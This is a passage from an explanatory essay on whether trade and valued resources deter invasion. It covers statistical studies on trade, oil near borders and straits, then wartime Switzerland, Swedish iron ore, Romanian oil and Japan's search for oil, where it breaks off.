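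They then simulated a 25% rise in the cost of sending Chinese goods to the United States, starting from 2018 trade levels. Chinese sales to America fell by about two-thirds, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell by about three percentage points. The starting point, a 100% chance of peace in 2018, is again an assumption. Mayer and colleagues say intelligence and diplomatic assessments would be a better basis for this figure, and they tried starting values as low as 60%.

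Both simulations find that less trade raises the risk of war. This does not independently confirm the air-freight study, because the bargaining model assumes that leaders with less to lose are more willing to fight. The simulations add an estimate of the effect's size, which is a few percentage points after very large changes in trade.

### Oil near a border

Oil can earn a country as much export revenue as electronics, but an invader can seize the land above it. In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) asked whether countries fight more when oil is within easy reach. An army that advances far into another country has longer supply lines, gives the defender more chances to stop it and meets more hostile civilians. If states fight to capture oil, they should do so mostly when it is near the border.

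In the 2013 version of the study, Caselli and colleagues followed 606 pairs of countries from 1946 to 2008. Each pair shared a border or lay within 400 miles of each other by sea. For every pair, they measured the distance from the nearest oilfield in one country to the border or coast of the other. They counted a year as hostile if a dispute between the two countries reached level 4 or 5, which excludes shows of force.

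| Location of oil | Probability of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, at the border | 11.6% |
| One country has oil, very far from the border | About the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middling distances | 4.1% |

Conflict is therefore three to four times as likely when only one country has oil and the oil lies right at the border. The last row fits the same explanation, because two countries with equally exposed oilfields each have something to gain and something to lose from war.

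Using distance makes this evidence more convincing than a simple comparison of countries with and without oil. Oil revenue buys weapons, and governments rich in oil may differ from others in many ways, but neither effect should depend on where the oil lies. Caselli and colleagues also compared each country's relations with its different neighbours, so that a generally aggressive government would not distort the result. A country's total oil wealth seemed to have little effect of its own.

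The location of borders might still bias the result, since states have sometimes fought over where to draw them because of oil. The result held for oil discovered after the border was settled, for winding borders that probably follow rivers and mountains, and for distances across water. Most of the effects lost statistical significance in comparisons of each pair of states only with its own past, because few pairs had a relevant oil discovery or border change.

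The oil owners do not appear to be the aggressors. They were less likely than other states to be classified as the attacker or as the side seeking to change the status quo, especially when their oil was close to the border. Caselli and colleagues treat these labels with caution, because a threatened state may strike first and deciding who started a conflict involves judgement.

### Straits and capes

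A conqueror can capture a strait, as it can an oilfield, but much of a strait's value comes from other countries' ships, which can stop coming. Gallea and Rohner (2021), in *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, studied fighting near such maritime chokepoints from 1989 to 2018. They divided the world's land into 64,818 squares, each 55 kilometres across.

Fighting was more common near the chokepoints overall. When world trade was low, being 1,100 kilometres closer to a chokepoint raised the likelihood of conflict by a quarter of the baseline risk, but during trade booms, being closer lowered it.

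Gallea and Rohner explain this by the behaviour of outside powers. When everybody's goods pass through a strait, major powers have strong reasons to keep it open, as when France and the Netherlands sent frigates to the Strait of Hormuz in early 2020. The study is the best statistical evidence discussed here for the protector's route to safety. However, it examines squares of land rather than governments, and the great powers can keep a strait open without caring who rules the shore. Heavy trade also does not guarantee calm. By 2026, CSIS described the same strait as "wreaking havoc on global supply chains".

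### Why trade and oil give opposite results

Statistical studies link conflict to lower levels of trade and to oil that is exposed to seizure. These findings are compatible because an invasion interrupts the attacker's trade with its victim but gives the attacker control of a nearby oilfield.

A neighbour that could seize a state's oil may not import any of it, while the customers with a reason to defend that state may be on another continent. Caselli and colleagues cite work by Indra de Soysa and others, who doubt that oil-rich states are attacked especially often, because superpowers that import oil often protect them. If so, the measured effect of oil near a border is what remains after protectors have deterred some attacks.

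Exposed oil raises the yearly risk of hostility from 3.1% to 11.6%. If each doubling of trade cuts the risk by 30%, the two neighbours would need about thirteen times as much trade with each other to bring the risk back to 3.1%. This estimate is rough because the studies use different samples and definitions of conflict, but it suggests that ordinary trade will rarely compensate for an asset that a neighbour can take.

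Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits this distinction. An article in War on the Rocks observes that trade volumes did not prevent the invasion, and that a conqueror gets the resources Moscow targeted, including oil, gas and farmland, by holding the territory. Trade and oil statistics cannot settle whether Russia invaded for those resources.

### What carries over to a small state facing a great power

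Global samples in these studies consist mostly of pairs of countries that have no serious quarrel, and even samples of neighbours contain many pairs of roughly equal strength. Cases like Switzerland and Nazi Germany, in which a great power seriously considered conquering a useful small neighbour, are too few to have much influence on the averages.

Martin and colleagues checked whether great powers behave differently in general. Pairs that included a permanent member of the UN Security Council had about 37% higher odds of a dispute, and allowing for this did not change the results on trade. This check accounts for the higher expected level of conflict in such pairs, but it does not test whether trade restrains great powers as much as it restrains other states.

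Most of the disputes fall far short of conquest. In the oil study, war occurred in 0.4% of the yearly observations and lesser uses of force, such as clashes, seizures or blockades, in 5.2%. Borders moved in only 0.4% of observations. Trade might discourage a government from shelling a border post but have no effect on a leader who has decided to annex the country, since that leader has already accepted much larger losses.

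Trade figures also do not show which state depends more on the other. If disputes become rarer as a small state trades more with a great power, the great power may be showing restraint, or the small state may be giving way before a dispute begins. Both would appear in the data as peace. Martin and colleagues found slightly fewer disputes between countries with very unequal military budgets, as one would expect if weak states often give way, but their data do not measure how much those states conceded.

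## Archival evidence on why Germany did not invade Switzerland

By the end of June 1940, Germany and Italy controlled the whole Swiss border except a short stretch near Geneva. The German army drafted plans to invade but never carried them out. Switzerland is therefore a rare case in which historians can compare an attacker's war plans with trade talks held at the same time.

One popular explanation is that Germany did not invade because Swiss banks were useful to it. While preparing for talks with the Allies in 1946, the directors of the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, likewise argued that their gold dealings and good relations with Germany had kept it from seriously considering an attack.

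### What Swiss finance did for Germany

The main account of these dealings is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), the final report of the Independent Commission of Experts. The Swiss parliament set up the commission in 1996, and it is often called the Bergier Commission after its chairman, Jean-François Bergier.

Between 1940 and 1945, the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, sold gold worth 1,231 million francs to the Swiss National Bank and another 101 million to Swiss commercial banks. Germany wanted francs because foreign sellers no longer accepted its own currency. For example, it could pay Portugal in francs for the tungsten that the German arms industry needed. Portugal's central bank then used the francs to buy gold from the Swiss National Bank, a neutral country's central bank, instead of getting it directly from the Reichsbank.

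Much of the gold was looted. The Reichsbank sent at least 1.6 billion francs' worth to Switzerland, although it had started the war with only about 1.1 billion, including the reserves of Austria and Czechoslovakia. Germany took almost 1.6 billion more from the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Independent Commission of Experts also traced just under 120 kilograms of the gold sold to Switzerland to victims of the Holocaust, from whom the SS had taken it.

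### The gold came after the danger

The German army began drafting plans to invade Switzerland, known as Tannenbaum, on 25 June 1940, just after the armistice with France. It had produced eight versions by 17 October and stopped work on the plans in November.

Before the invasion planning began, the Swiss National Bank had bought only 27 million francs' worth of gold from the Reichsbank since the start of the war, all of it between March and May 1940. That was about 2% of what it would buy during the whole war. The Reichsbank sold no gold in Switzerland from June until October, and in July the Swiss sold 19.5 million francs' worth to Germany. Small sales to the National Bank resumed in October, as the invasion planning was ending, but the very large ones began only in the last quarter of 1941.

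This timing is central to the historian Farquet's argument in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (2022) that finance played almost no part in keeping the country independent. Swiss banks had promised Britain a credit of 100 million francs in the spring but withdrew the offer in mid-May. Germany did not ask them for a loan that summer. When the Swiss foreign minister, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, tried to win over German diplomats in September, he told them that bankers were becoming less important in the Swiss economy.

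Germany might still have spared Switzerland because it expected to need the banks later. The evidence most often cited for this is a remark by the Reichsbank's vice-president, Emil Puhl, that the free exchange of the franc "constitutes a reason for leaving Switzerland free". But the remark survives only in a letter that Per Jacobsson, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote in November 1940, when the invasion plans were already being abandoned. Farquet adds that Jacobsson's bank was pressing the Swiss not to introduce currency controls, so it had an interest in passing on such a remark.

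German leaders also probably did not foresee how useful the Swiss franc would become. In 1940 they could still use dollars in most international markets, and Nazi economic planners regarded free currencies as a relic of the order they meant to replace. Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 even though it had used the country more than Switzerland as an offshore banking centre between the wars.

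### Why Germany had little reason to invade

Farquet ranks German military priorities, and the terrain that shaped them, first among the reasons that Switzerland survived. Until June 1940, Germany's main aim in the west was to defeat France. Mountains would have slowed any advance through Switzerland around the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications. Belgium and the Netherlands offered easier ground, and an attack there would draw Allied troops north. Switzerland was more useful as a neutral barrier. In August 1939, Hitler told a Swiss diplomat that it "covers my flank".

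After France fell, Germany could have defeated the isolated Swiss but had little to gain from it. Occupying the mountainous country would have tied down troops that Hitler wanted first for an invasion of Britain and then for the war against the Soviet Union.

The second reason was Italy's reluctance. From August, the German plans assumed that Italy would join the attack, but Italian leaders preferred to keep a buffer between themselves and their stronger ally. Italy drew up its own plans, mainly in case Germany moved first. After Italy's poor performance against France, German officers doubted that Italian troops could do their part, and the two governments would have had trouble agreeing on a dividing line.

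Swiss finance was more active in Italy. In the summer of 1940, Swiss banks lent Italy 125 million francs, partly because the Swiss government saw Italy as a moderating influence on Germany. But on 17 June, when the German and Italian envoys in Bern discussed an invasion of Switzerland, the Italians were already less enthusiastic than the Germans. The loan therefore probably did not create Italy's goodwill, though it may have helped to preserve it.

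The third cause was railway traffic through the Alps, which Farquet considers Switzerland's only real asset. The other causes had little to do with the Swiss government's actions.

Farquet worked mainly from Swiss, British and French diplomatic papers and relied largely on earlier historians for the German military evidence. The ranking of reasons why Germany did not invade is a judgement, and no German document sets out the reasons in order. The chronology of the gold sales is more certain because it comes from the banks' own records.

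### The Alpine tunnels

Italy produced only about a fifth of the coal it needed. Until the summer of 1940, three-quarters of its coal imports came by sea. The British blockade then forced Germany to supply its ally by land, and Switzerland had the best railways across the Alps. Its two main lines, through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, were electrified. The Gotthard route also had two tracks for almost its whole length, while the Brenner line through Austria had only one.

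The figures collected by the Independent Commission of Experts show how quickly Italy came to depend on the Swiss route.

| Year | Italian coal imports (million tonnes) | Amount through Switzerland (million tonnes) | Share through Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1939 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 1941 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 51% |
| 1942 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 48% |
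| 1943 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 1944 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

An invader could lose this route if the Swiss blew up the tunnels. In July 1940 the Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, began to withdraw most of the remaining troops to a fortified area in the Alps called the redoubt. Presence Switzerland's *Switzerland during the war years (1914-1945)*, a summary from the Swiss foreign ministry, explains the reasoning that trains would keep running between Germany and Italy as long as both countries left Switzerland alone, but an invasion would cut the links permanently.

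At least one senior German official took this threat seriously. On 8 October 1940, Ernst von Weizsäcker, the top civil servant in the German foreign ministry and a former envoy to Bern, wrote to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, advising against an invasion. Weizsäcker thought the Swiss could not seriously resist but would "probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels after all". He also warned that Italy wanted a border far to the north of the Alpine ridge. The letter is good evidence that the tunnels mattered in Berlin, though it does not show how much they mattered to Hitler, who had other reasons to leave Switzerland alone.

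In 1940 the threat to blow up the tunnels was largely a bluff. Farquet dates the completion of the demolition scheme to 1942, and the Independent Commission of Experts found that the tunnels were still only partly mined that summer. The work was expensive and endangered trains, and the railways and other interest groups resisted it. But the Germans seem to have believed from 1940 that the charges were already in place, so the bluff could still deter them. If German commanders had known that the charges were not in place, they might have hoped to capture the tunnels intact in a surprise attack, and the railway would have become a reason to invade.

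The tunnels also put Switzerland at risk. In late June 1940, the head of the German trade delegation, Hans Richard Hemmen, warned that closing the route would be a reason for war. The Swiss could threaten to destroy the tunnels if Germany attacked, but they could not safely threaten to stop the trains over a trade dispute, and they never used the transit traffic to bargain in economic negotiations. The traffic gave them some protection against invasion but hardly any leverage over terms of trade.

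Germany kept sending coal to Italy through Switzerland until the last months of the war. The railways did little to check what else the wagons contained. After Germany occupied northern Italy in 1943, trains also carried plundered machinery and raw materials north through Switzerland, until the Swiss authorities began to restrict this traffic.

### The army and Hitler's intentions

Many historians writing in the 1980s and 1990s gave the Swiss army more credit than Farquet does. The army did look willing to fight in the spring of 1940. Swiss pilots shot down German aircraft that entered their airspace, and British censors who read letters from Switzerland in May found none that proposed surrendering at once. German planners also expected resistance. Most of their drafts called for 9 to 11.5 divisions, and they thought Swiss soldiers fought well but lacked experience and equipment.

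The argument is weaker for the months after France fell. The Swiss army had counted on French help, which could no longer come. From July the government cut the number of men under arms from about 450,000 to 150,000, partly to appease Germany. A Swiss report of 13 August found that three-quarters of the troops no longer expected to be ordered to fight if Germany attacked. In October, a German military study predicted a quick surrender, though the Independent Commission of Experts suspects that the prediction would have proved wrong.

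Even so, the army's contribution is hard to separate from that of the tunnels. Troops had to guard the tunnels and set off the charges, and a country expected to give in without a fight, as Denmark had, could not have convincingly threatened to blow them up. The military historian Hans Senn largely agreed with Farquet about German strategy and Italy, but gave less weight to the transit traffic.

Klaus Urner argues that the danger was greater than Farquet allows. According to Urner, on 24 June 1940 Hitler expressed an intention to invade, after learning that the armistice had left a gap near Geneva through which the Swiss could still trade with unoccupied France. Farquet replies that the sources are too limited to support this, and that within days Hitler seems to have ruled out an immediate attack.

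How much the railway protected Switzerland depends on which view is right. If Hitler had little interest in the country, even a modest loss could have been enough to deter him, and Switzerland might have been safe without the tunnels. If Urner is right, something must have restrained Hitler, and the risk to the coal route is a more plausible explanation than the banks.

### Whether finance mattered later

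Hans Ulrich Jost has argued that the financial centre was a key part of Switzerland's survival strategy. Farquet concedes that almost all Swiss economic historians who have studied the question share this view to some degree. The view is more plausible for the years after 1940.

In June 1941 the United States froze the assets of continental European countries. The Swiss franc then became the only freely convertible currency open to Germany and its partners. Germany paid for less than a tenth of its foreign purchases in foreign currency, but some of the materials it most wanted were hard to get without it. Romania, which supplied Germany with oil, refused to sign economic agreements unless Germany paid in francs. The Reichsbank called its gold and currency dealings in Switzerland "of vital importance to the war".

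Germany could do without Swiss goods more easily than without the transit route through Switzerland. Swiss arms deliveries equalled about 1% of Germany's own output of finished weapons, and Switzerland had nothing as important to the German war economy as Swedish iron ore. According to the Independent Commission of Experts, over the whole war German authorities valued the transit route above Swiss arms and electricity, and almost as highly as the Swiss financial centre.

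The franc's value to Germany also depended on Swiss independence. Other countries wanted the franc because it was the freely convertible currency of an independent state, and they would probably have stopped accepting it if Germany had occupied Switzerland. After 1941, German leaders therefore had a financial reason not to invade that had barely existed in 1940.

There is some evidence that Switzerland's usefulness softened German trade policy. In 1943 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the head of the armed forces high command, Wilhelm Keitel, wanted to withhold raw materials from Switzerland to force it to supply more. Hitler sided with the more moderate ministries. *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War* (James and Tanner 1998) reports that by 1944 German negotiators had orders to avoid an economic war with Switzerland. They were willing to give up Swiss war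 materials, and cared most about rail transit, gold and access to currency.

However, these decisions were about trade, and Germany was no longer seriously preparing to invade. The Swiss feared an attack in March 1943, but the Independent Commission of Experts judged the military threat to be small. Perhaps German generals made no new plans because the franc was so valuable, but they also needed their divisions in the Soviet Union. The Commission accepted that financial services might have made Switzerland safer, but rejected the bank directors' claim that protecting the country had been their main motive. It left the broader question of economic deterrence to future research.

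### What Switzerland paid

Germany could also exploit Switzerland's need for coal. From 11 June 1940, during talks on a new trade agreement, it drastically cut coal deliveries to the Swiss. Switzerland had no coal supplier outside Axis control and depended on Germany and Italy for much of its imported food. Switzerland's control of the tunnels did not prevent the cut, because it could not retaliate by stopping coal shipments to Italy without risking war.

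Under the agreement of 9 August, Switzerland stopped exporting war materials to Britain and let Germany closely supervise its foreign trade. It also gave Germany a state credit of 124 million francs to buy Swiss goods, mainly arms. These terms were incompatible with strict neutrality. But the Swiss kept a little trade with Britain, and the British Foreign Office still treated them as a friendly country.

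Farquet considers it an exaggeration to say that Switzerland had to make this agreement to survive. The German army completed new drafts of its invasion plan on 8 and 12 August, just before and just after the signing. The concessions may have helped appease Germany, but they did not stop the planning.

Switzerland made its largest payment a year later, in July 1941, when it raised the credit to 850 million francs. The main danger of invasion had passed, but Germany was then at the height of its power and could still cut off Swiss supplies. This resembles the bargaining model discussed earlier, in which the side with more to lose makes concessions even when peace is certain. The senior trade official Jean Hotz later defended the deal, estimating that without it Switzerland would have had to spend about a billion francs a year on extra mobilization.

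Switzerland gave up less at home. Its government introduced some press censorship but refused German demands to dismiss newspaper editors, and it banned the main Swiss Nazi party in November 1940. Proposals for a more authoritarian constitution, which came mostly from Swiss conservatives, had faded by the end of that year. Abroad, the Swiss regained some freedom from 1943, as Germany began to lose the war and the Allies pressed them to reduce their exports. But the National Bank kept accepting German gold until April 1945.

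## Swedish iron ore and Romanian oil in the Second World War

Sweden and Romania both declared neutrality in September 1939, and both sold Germany a material that it could hardly replace. Sweden stayed out of the war. Romania became Germany's ally in 1940, suffered heavy Allied bombing and ended the war under Soviet occupation.

Germany relied on Swedish iron ore and Romanian oil to a similar extent, so the degree of its reliance cannot explain why the two countries fared so differently. In 1941 Sweden supplied 27% of the iron in Germany's ore. Figures in Dahlquist (2024), *Oil and Iron*, imply that Romania supplied about a third of the oil that Germany obtained that year from Romania, German wells and German synthetic fuel plants combined.

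### How essential the ore was

Just before the war, Sweden mined about 14 million tons of ore a year, and Germany bought nine or ten million. Most of the exported ore came from Kiruna and Gällivare in the far north and was about 60% iron. Trains took it either to Luleå, a Swedish port on the Baltic that froze from about December to April, or across the border to Narvik in Norway, which stayed open all year. Ships from Narvik could sail south inside Norway's territorial waters, where the British navy could not legally stop them.

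The table uses figures from Fritz (1979), in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*. The figures are for the iron content of the ore only, in millions of tons.

| Year | From Sweden | From annexed and occupied territory | Total German supply | Swedish share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–38 average | 5.3 | – | 12.1 | 43% |
| 1939 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 15.1 | 41% |
| 1940 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 40% |
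| 1941 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 18.7 | 27% |
| 1942 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 18.2 | 23% |
| 1943 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 27% |
| 1944 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 24% |

In late 1939 Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare believed that Germany could not fight actively for more than a year without Swedish ore. De Geer (1939), in *The Importance of Sweden's Iron-Ore in the Present War*, thought such claims exaggerated. De Geer was a mining engineer but also a member of the Swedish parliament, and Swedish politicians had good reason to play down the ore's importance while the Allies were considering an attack on the mines. The historian Alan Milward later called the Allied view "quite wrong", and Gilmour (2025) accepts that judgement in *Justifiable caution*.

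Germany probably became less vulnerable to a loss of Swedish ore in June 1940. Until then Sweden supplied two-fifths of Germany's iron, and a severe winter had reduced German ore stocks from 4.2 million tons to 1.8 million by April. The remaining stocks could have replaced Swedish deliveries for four months at most, so a long interruption would have hurt. Then Germany captured the mines of France and Luxembourg. In 1941 its non-Swedish ore contained 13.7 million tons of iron, slightly more than its total supply in 1940, including Swedish ore. Even if the British ministry's forecast was sound at first, it was out of date within months.

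Fritz gives two reasons why Germany still wanted the ore. Its high iron content saved furnace capacity, labour and about two million tons of coal a year. Some of it was low-phosphorus ore, which German industry needed for high-quality steel and armaments and could not get elsewhere.

The second reason applied to only part of the trade. When the Allies made Sweden reduce its planned ore exports for 1944 from ten million tons to seven, Germany protested but accepted the cut because it did not affect the low-phosphorus ore. The irreplaceable part was therefore at most seven-tenths of normal exports, and perhaps much less.

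### Ball bearings

Both sides also relied on Sweden for ball bearings, which aircraft, tanks and most other machines need. Golson (2012), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, found that the Swedish industry provided about 58% of Germany's supply and 31% of Britain's. According to VoxEU, substitutes that Britain and Germany made from their own steel failed much more often, which grounded many British planes.

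These percentages overstate the Swedish government's leverage because they include the output of Swedish subsidiaries inside Germany and Britain. Direct exports from Sweden covered only about 10% of German supplies and 15% of British ones. The government could stop those exports, but Golson concludes that it would have struggled to withhold the rest. Germany also did not need to invade Sweden to control factories already on German soil.

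Selling to both sides gave each some reason to tolerate Swedish neutrality. Sweden let the British use its territory to get bearings out through the German blockade. When the Allies later demanded cuts in sales to Germany, Sweden reduced its exports of finished bearings from 6,129 tons in 1943 to 1,016 in 1944. But it raised exports of the steel used to make them from 12,520 tons to 20,820, and Fritz reports that the Allies did not notice.

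### How the ore put Sweden and Norway in danger

Britain first tried to keep Swedish iron ore from Germany by buying it. After 1936 it bought more than its steel industry needed, but an economic downturn in 1938 ended this policy, and Germany took the 2.2 million tons meant for Britain. In April 1939 a British official, Frank Ashton-Gwatkin, warned the Swedes that Britain would have to destroy their mines.

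After the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, Britain and France asked Norway and Sweden to let an expedition through to help the Finns, but Gilmour says its real purpose was to seize the mines and the railway. The main force would land at Narvik, follow the railway to Kiruna and Gällivare, and continue to Luleå. The Allies expected Germany to counterattack and planned to send up to 100,000 British and 50,000 French soldiers.

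Both Scandinavian governments refused. On 12 March 1940 the British cabinet approved a landing anyway, hoping they would give in, but Finland made peace that night and the Allies called off the expedition. Sweden had come close to becoming a battlefield because its ore was useful to Germany.

The Allies then turned back to the sea route. On 8 April British ships laid mines in Norwegian waters to force the ore ships into the open sea, and British troops were ready to occupy Narvik and other ports if Germany reacted. A German invasion fleet was already on its way and attacked Norway the next day.

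The ore was only one of Germany's reasons for invading Norway. The German navy had wanted Norwegian bases since the 1920s so that a British blockade could not trap its ships in the North Sea. Its commander, Erich Raeder, calculated that losing the Narvik route would cost Germany 2.5 to 3.5 million tons of ore a year, but he does not seem to have considered this catastrophic. Allied interest in the mines made invading Norway more urgent for Hitler. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum lists access to the Atlantic and the safety of the ore shipments among the results of the German victory. Norway was invaded partly because Sweden's ore exports depended on its port in winter.

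Even Germany's enemies could have an interest in seeing it invade Sweden. In May 1940, while the fighting in Norway continued, the British Foreign Office's most senior official wrote that "the best thing that could happen would be a Swedish-German war". Britain wanted to deprive Germany of Swedish ore, and a war that wrecked the mines would have done that.

### Whether the ore kept Germany out

When Germany invaded Norway and Denmark, it planned to tell Sweden that pro-German neutrality and full deliveries of goods were "the sole road to preservation of its independence". This is the most direct evidence that the ore protected Sweden. It also shows how limited the protection was, since it depended on continued deliveries.

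A German invasion of Sweden would have put the ore supply at risk. The northern mines depended on electricity and a railway through nearly empty country, and both were easy to sabotage. In early 1940, German military intelligence itself proposed wrecking the mines, railways and power supply if the Allies landed in Norway, but Hitler rejected the plan to keep the coming invasion of Norway secret. Retreating Swedish troops could have done similar damage. On the figures above, Germany would have lost about 40% of its iron in 1940, or 27% in 1941, if it had gone without Swedish ore for the year.

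It is less clear whether this risk restrained Hitler, because Germany had little to gain from invading Sweden. Gilmour found no evidence of a German plan to invade in 1940. According to *German Plans for an Invasion of Sweden in 1943* (Pozzato and Samuels, 2022), Germany saw no benefit in occupying Sweden, since the war had already cut off its trade with Britain. Sweden's coast, unlike Norway's, could not give the German navy access to the Atlantic. German steel companies also owned some low-phosphorus mines in central Sweden, so they could get that ore without an invasion.

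Control of Norway and Denmark also gave Germany ways to put pressure on Sweden. Before the war Sweden had bought 38% of its coal and coke from Britain and 32% from Poland. After April 1940 it depended entirely on Germany and German-occupied Poland for both. Fritz shows that by August 1941 Sweden was paying more than twice as much for German coal as in 1938, while the price of its ore had fallen by 1%. Finland and Switzerland got even worse terms, which suggests that the ore helped Sweden somewhat.

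The Swedish army is a weaker explanation for why Germany did not invade in 1940, when the army was short of modern equipment, than in later years. By July 1943 it had 367,000 men. In March of that year a German general, Adolf von Schell, had completed a study for an invasion, and Pozzato and Samuels conclude that it was more than a training exercise. The study assumed that Allied troops had landed in northern Norway and were advancing on Kiruna, so here too the ore was a reason to invade. Schell's superiors expected little Swedish resistance but still thought the operation would need about a dozen divisions. Germany could not spare that many, and in August it moved Schell's own tank division to France. By December the German command in Norway thought that an invasion with its two reserve divisions would certainly get stuck.

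In March 1943 Hitler complained that the Swedes obviously knew "that I can do nothing to them". That could mean that Germany needed the ore too much to attack, or that it had no troops available. The lack of troops is probably the better explanation, given the state of the German army after its defeat at Stalingrad.

In the VoxEU column, Golson argues more broadly that neutral countries survived by combining military defence with economic concessions valuable enough for the belligerents to respect their independence. This fits Sweden, but it is hard to test using only the six European states still independent or unaligned in 1945. The Netherlands had also been useful to Germany, as the Swiss comparison showed, and Germany invaded it anyway. Sweden's advantage was that Germany could get the ore without occupying the country and had no other pressing use for its territory.

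Sweden might even have been safer without ore in early 1940. The Allied expedition would have had no mines to seize, and Germany would have had less reason to fear such an expedition. After April the ore was more helpful, because Sweden could exchange it for coal and it made Germany prefer an undamaged, cooperative supplier.

### What Sweden conceded

Germany also wanted to move soldiers across Sweden. The Swedish government refused in April 1940, while Norway was still fighting, but agreed in June after the Norwegians surrendered. The prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, privately admitted that this departed from neutrality. Swedish railways eventually carried more than two million German soldiers to and from Norway, a figure that presumably counts each journey separately.

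In June 1941 Germany demanded passage through Sweden for a whole armed division going from Norway to Finland to fight the Soviet Union. After a cabinet crisis, the Swedish government let its 14,712 men through. Gilmour found no German plan to attack if Sweden refused and regards the threat as a bluff, but the cabinet could not know that. A German diplomat stationed in Stockholm said after the war that he had expected an attack three times, twice over these demands for transit.

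Sweden also censored criticism of Hitler, gave Germany trade credits from the autumn of 1941, and let it keep depots of food and fuel in the north. Swedish warships escorted German convoys through Swedish waters. Letting German forces use its telegraph lines also helped Sweden, which secretly broke their codes and read the messages to follow German troop movements near its borders.

Historians disagree about how much Sweden needed to accommodate Germany. Fritz, Karlsson and Karlsson, in *En (o)moralisk handel?* (An (im)moral trade?), an anthology on Swedish trade with Nazi Germany, argue that Sweden had some room to resist but used it only sometimes. Late in 1941 Sweden refused several more German requests for transit and equipment, and its commander-in-chief noted that Germany had not mentioned reprisals. Gilmour defends the government's caution because a mistake could have cost thousands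 of civilian lives and Swedish leaders could not rely on Hitler to act rationally.

Sweden became more independent as Germany weakened. In August 1943, it ended the regular transit of German soldiers through its territory. Germany still wanted Swedish ore, and Sweden supplied about the same share of German iron in 1943 as in 1941, so the change came from the course of the war.

### Romania's oil and its alliance with Germany

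About 80% of Romania's oil came from the Prahova Valley, and most of the refineries were near the city of Ploiești. Romania produced 6.6 million tons of crude oil in 1938 but sold Germany only 447,000 tons, hardly more than it sold Britain.

That balance soon shifted as Romania promised Germany more oil in December 1938 and opened its wider economy to German companies in a treaty of March 1939. Britain and France responded with trade agreements and guaranteed Romania's independence in April. Romanian leaders accepted the guarantee but doubted that such distant countries could defend Romania.

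Britain also tried to stop the oil from reaching Germany. It bought large quantities itself, and its agents sank barges to block the Danube. It asked Romania to dismantle its oil industry in return for compensation, but the Romanian government refused. As with Sweden, the potential protector cared more about denying the resource to the attacker than about preserving it.

The Soviet Union was a more immediate threat. When it occupied eastern Poland in September 1939, its border with Romania grew longer, and Romania began to buy large quantities of weapons, which Germany supplied quickly in exchange for oil. In June 1940, after France fell, the Soviet Union forced Romania to hand over Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, and Britain did not help. Romania joined the Axis that November and took part in the invasion of the Soviet Union the following June.

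Romanian oil deliveries to Germany and its armies rose from about 1.2 million tons in 1940 to nearly 3 million in 1941. Germany also took over several Romanian oil companies from their foreign owners, some of whom were in countries it had conquered. Romania could still bargain. Dahlquist reports that its oil prices rose by 200% in 1942, while the price of Swedish ore rose by no more than 25%. Germany responded by charging Romania more for German goods. It also threatened to invade whenever the Romanians proposed to reduce supplies, so Romania still risked a German attack despite the alliance.

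Germany defended the oil much more heavily than Romania could have alone. It sent about 50,000 air force personnel, most of them to the refineries, along with anti-aircraft guns and fighter planes. Germany's enemies wanted to destroy this oil supply. Soviet planes bombed the refineries in July 1941, and American planes bombed them in June 1942 and August 1943. These attacks did not stop production for long, but from the spring of 1944 the bombing was continuous.

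On 23 August 1944, as the Soviet army advanced, Romania arrested its dictator, Ion Antonescu, and changed sides. Hitler ordered German troops to seize the oilfields and recapture Bucharest, but they failed. The Soviet army then occupied the country. Under the armistice, Romania had to pay the Soviet Union 300 million dollars in goods, including oil products.

### Why the outcomes differed

Romania's position next to the Soviet Union probably mattered more than its oil. The Soviet Union bordered Romania and claimed some of its land, while Finland lay between Sweden and the Soviet Union. Finland had nothing like Romania's oil, but it too lost territory to the Soviet Union in 1940, sought German protection and joined the invasion of 1941. Soviet troops also occupied Poland and Bulgaria, so oil is not needed to explain the Soviet occupation of Romania. The oil does help to explain the German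 garrison and the scale of the bombing.

Romania also depended more on Germany for weapons than Sweden did. Sweden bought some German weapons, but war material never made up more than 7% of its imports from Germany, and Swedish companies such as Bofors and Volvo greatly expanded arms production. Romania needed weapons urgently and had fewer ways to get them. It could pay for German weapons with oil, but each purchase made it more dependent on Germany.

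Neutrality limited what the Allies were willing to do to Sweden, but it did not make Swedes entirely safe. Soviet submarines sank Swedish ore ships and a civilian ferry, and the Americans threatened to bomb Sweden over its ball bearings. But Sweden needed oil from the West, so the Allies could pressure it by threatening to stop shipments. Under this pressure, Sweden closed its Baltic ports to German ships and stopped exporting ore to Germany in January 1945, without the Allies ever bombing the mines. The Allies had no such means of persuading Romania, which was fighting against them.

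## Cases in which valued resources brought invasion

Germany got most of the Swedish ore and Romanian oil it wanted from governments that agreed to sell. Japan also tried to buy oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, but invaded the colony in the winter of 1941–42.

### Japan's attempts to buy oil

In the late 1930s Japan produced about 8,000 barrels of oil a day, less than a tenth of what it needed (Goralski and Freeburg, *Oil & War*, 1987). About 80% of its oil imports came from the United States. Some American officials wanted to stop these sales because Japan was fighting a war of conquest in China. Others warned that an embargo would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of Southeast Asia, as State Department experts had concluded by 1938.

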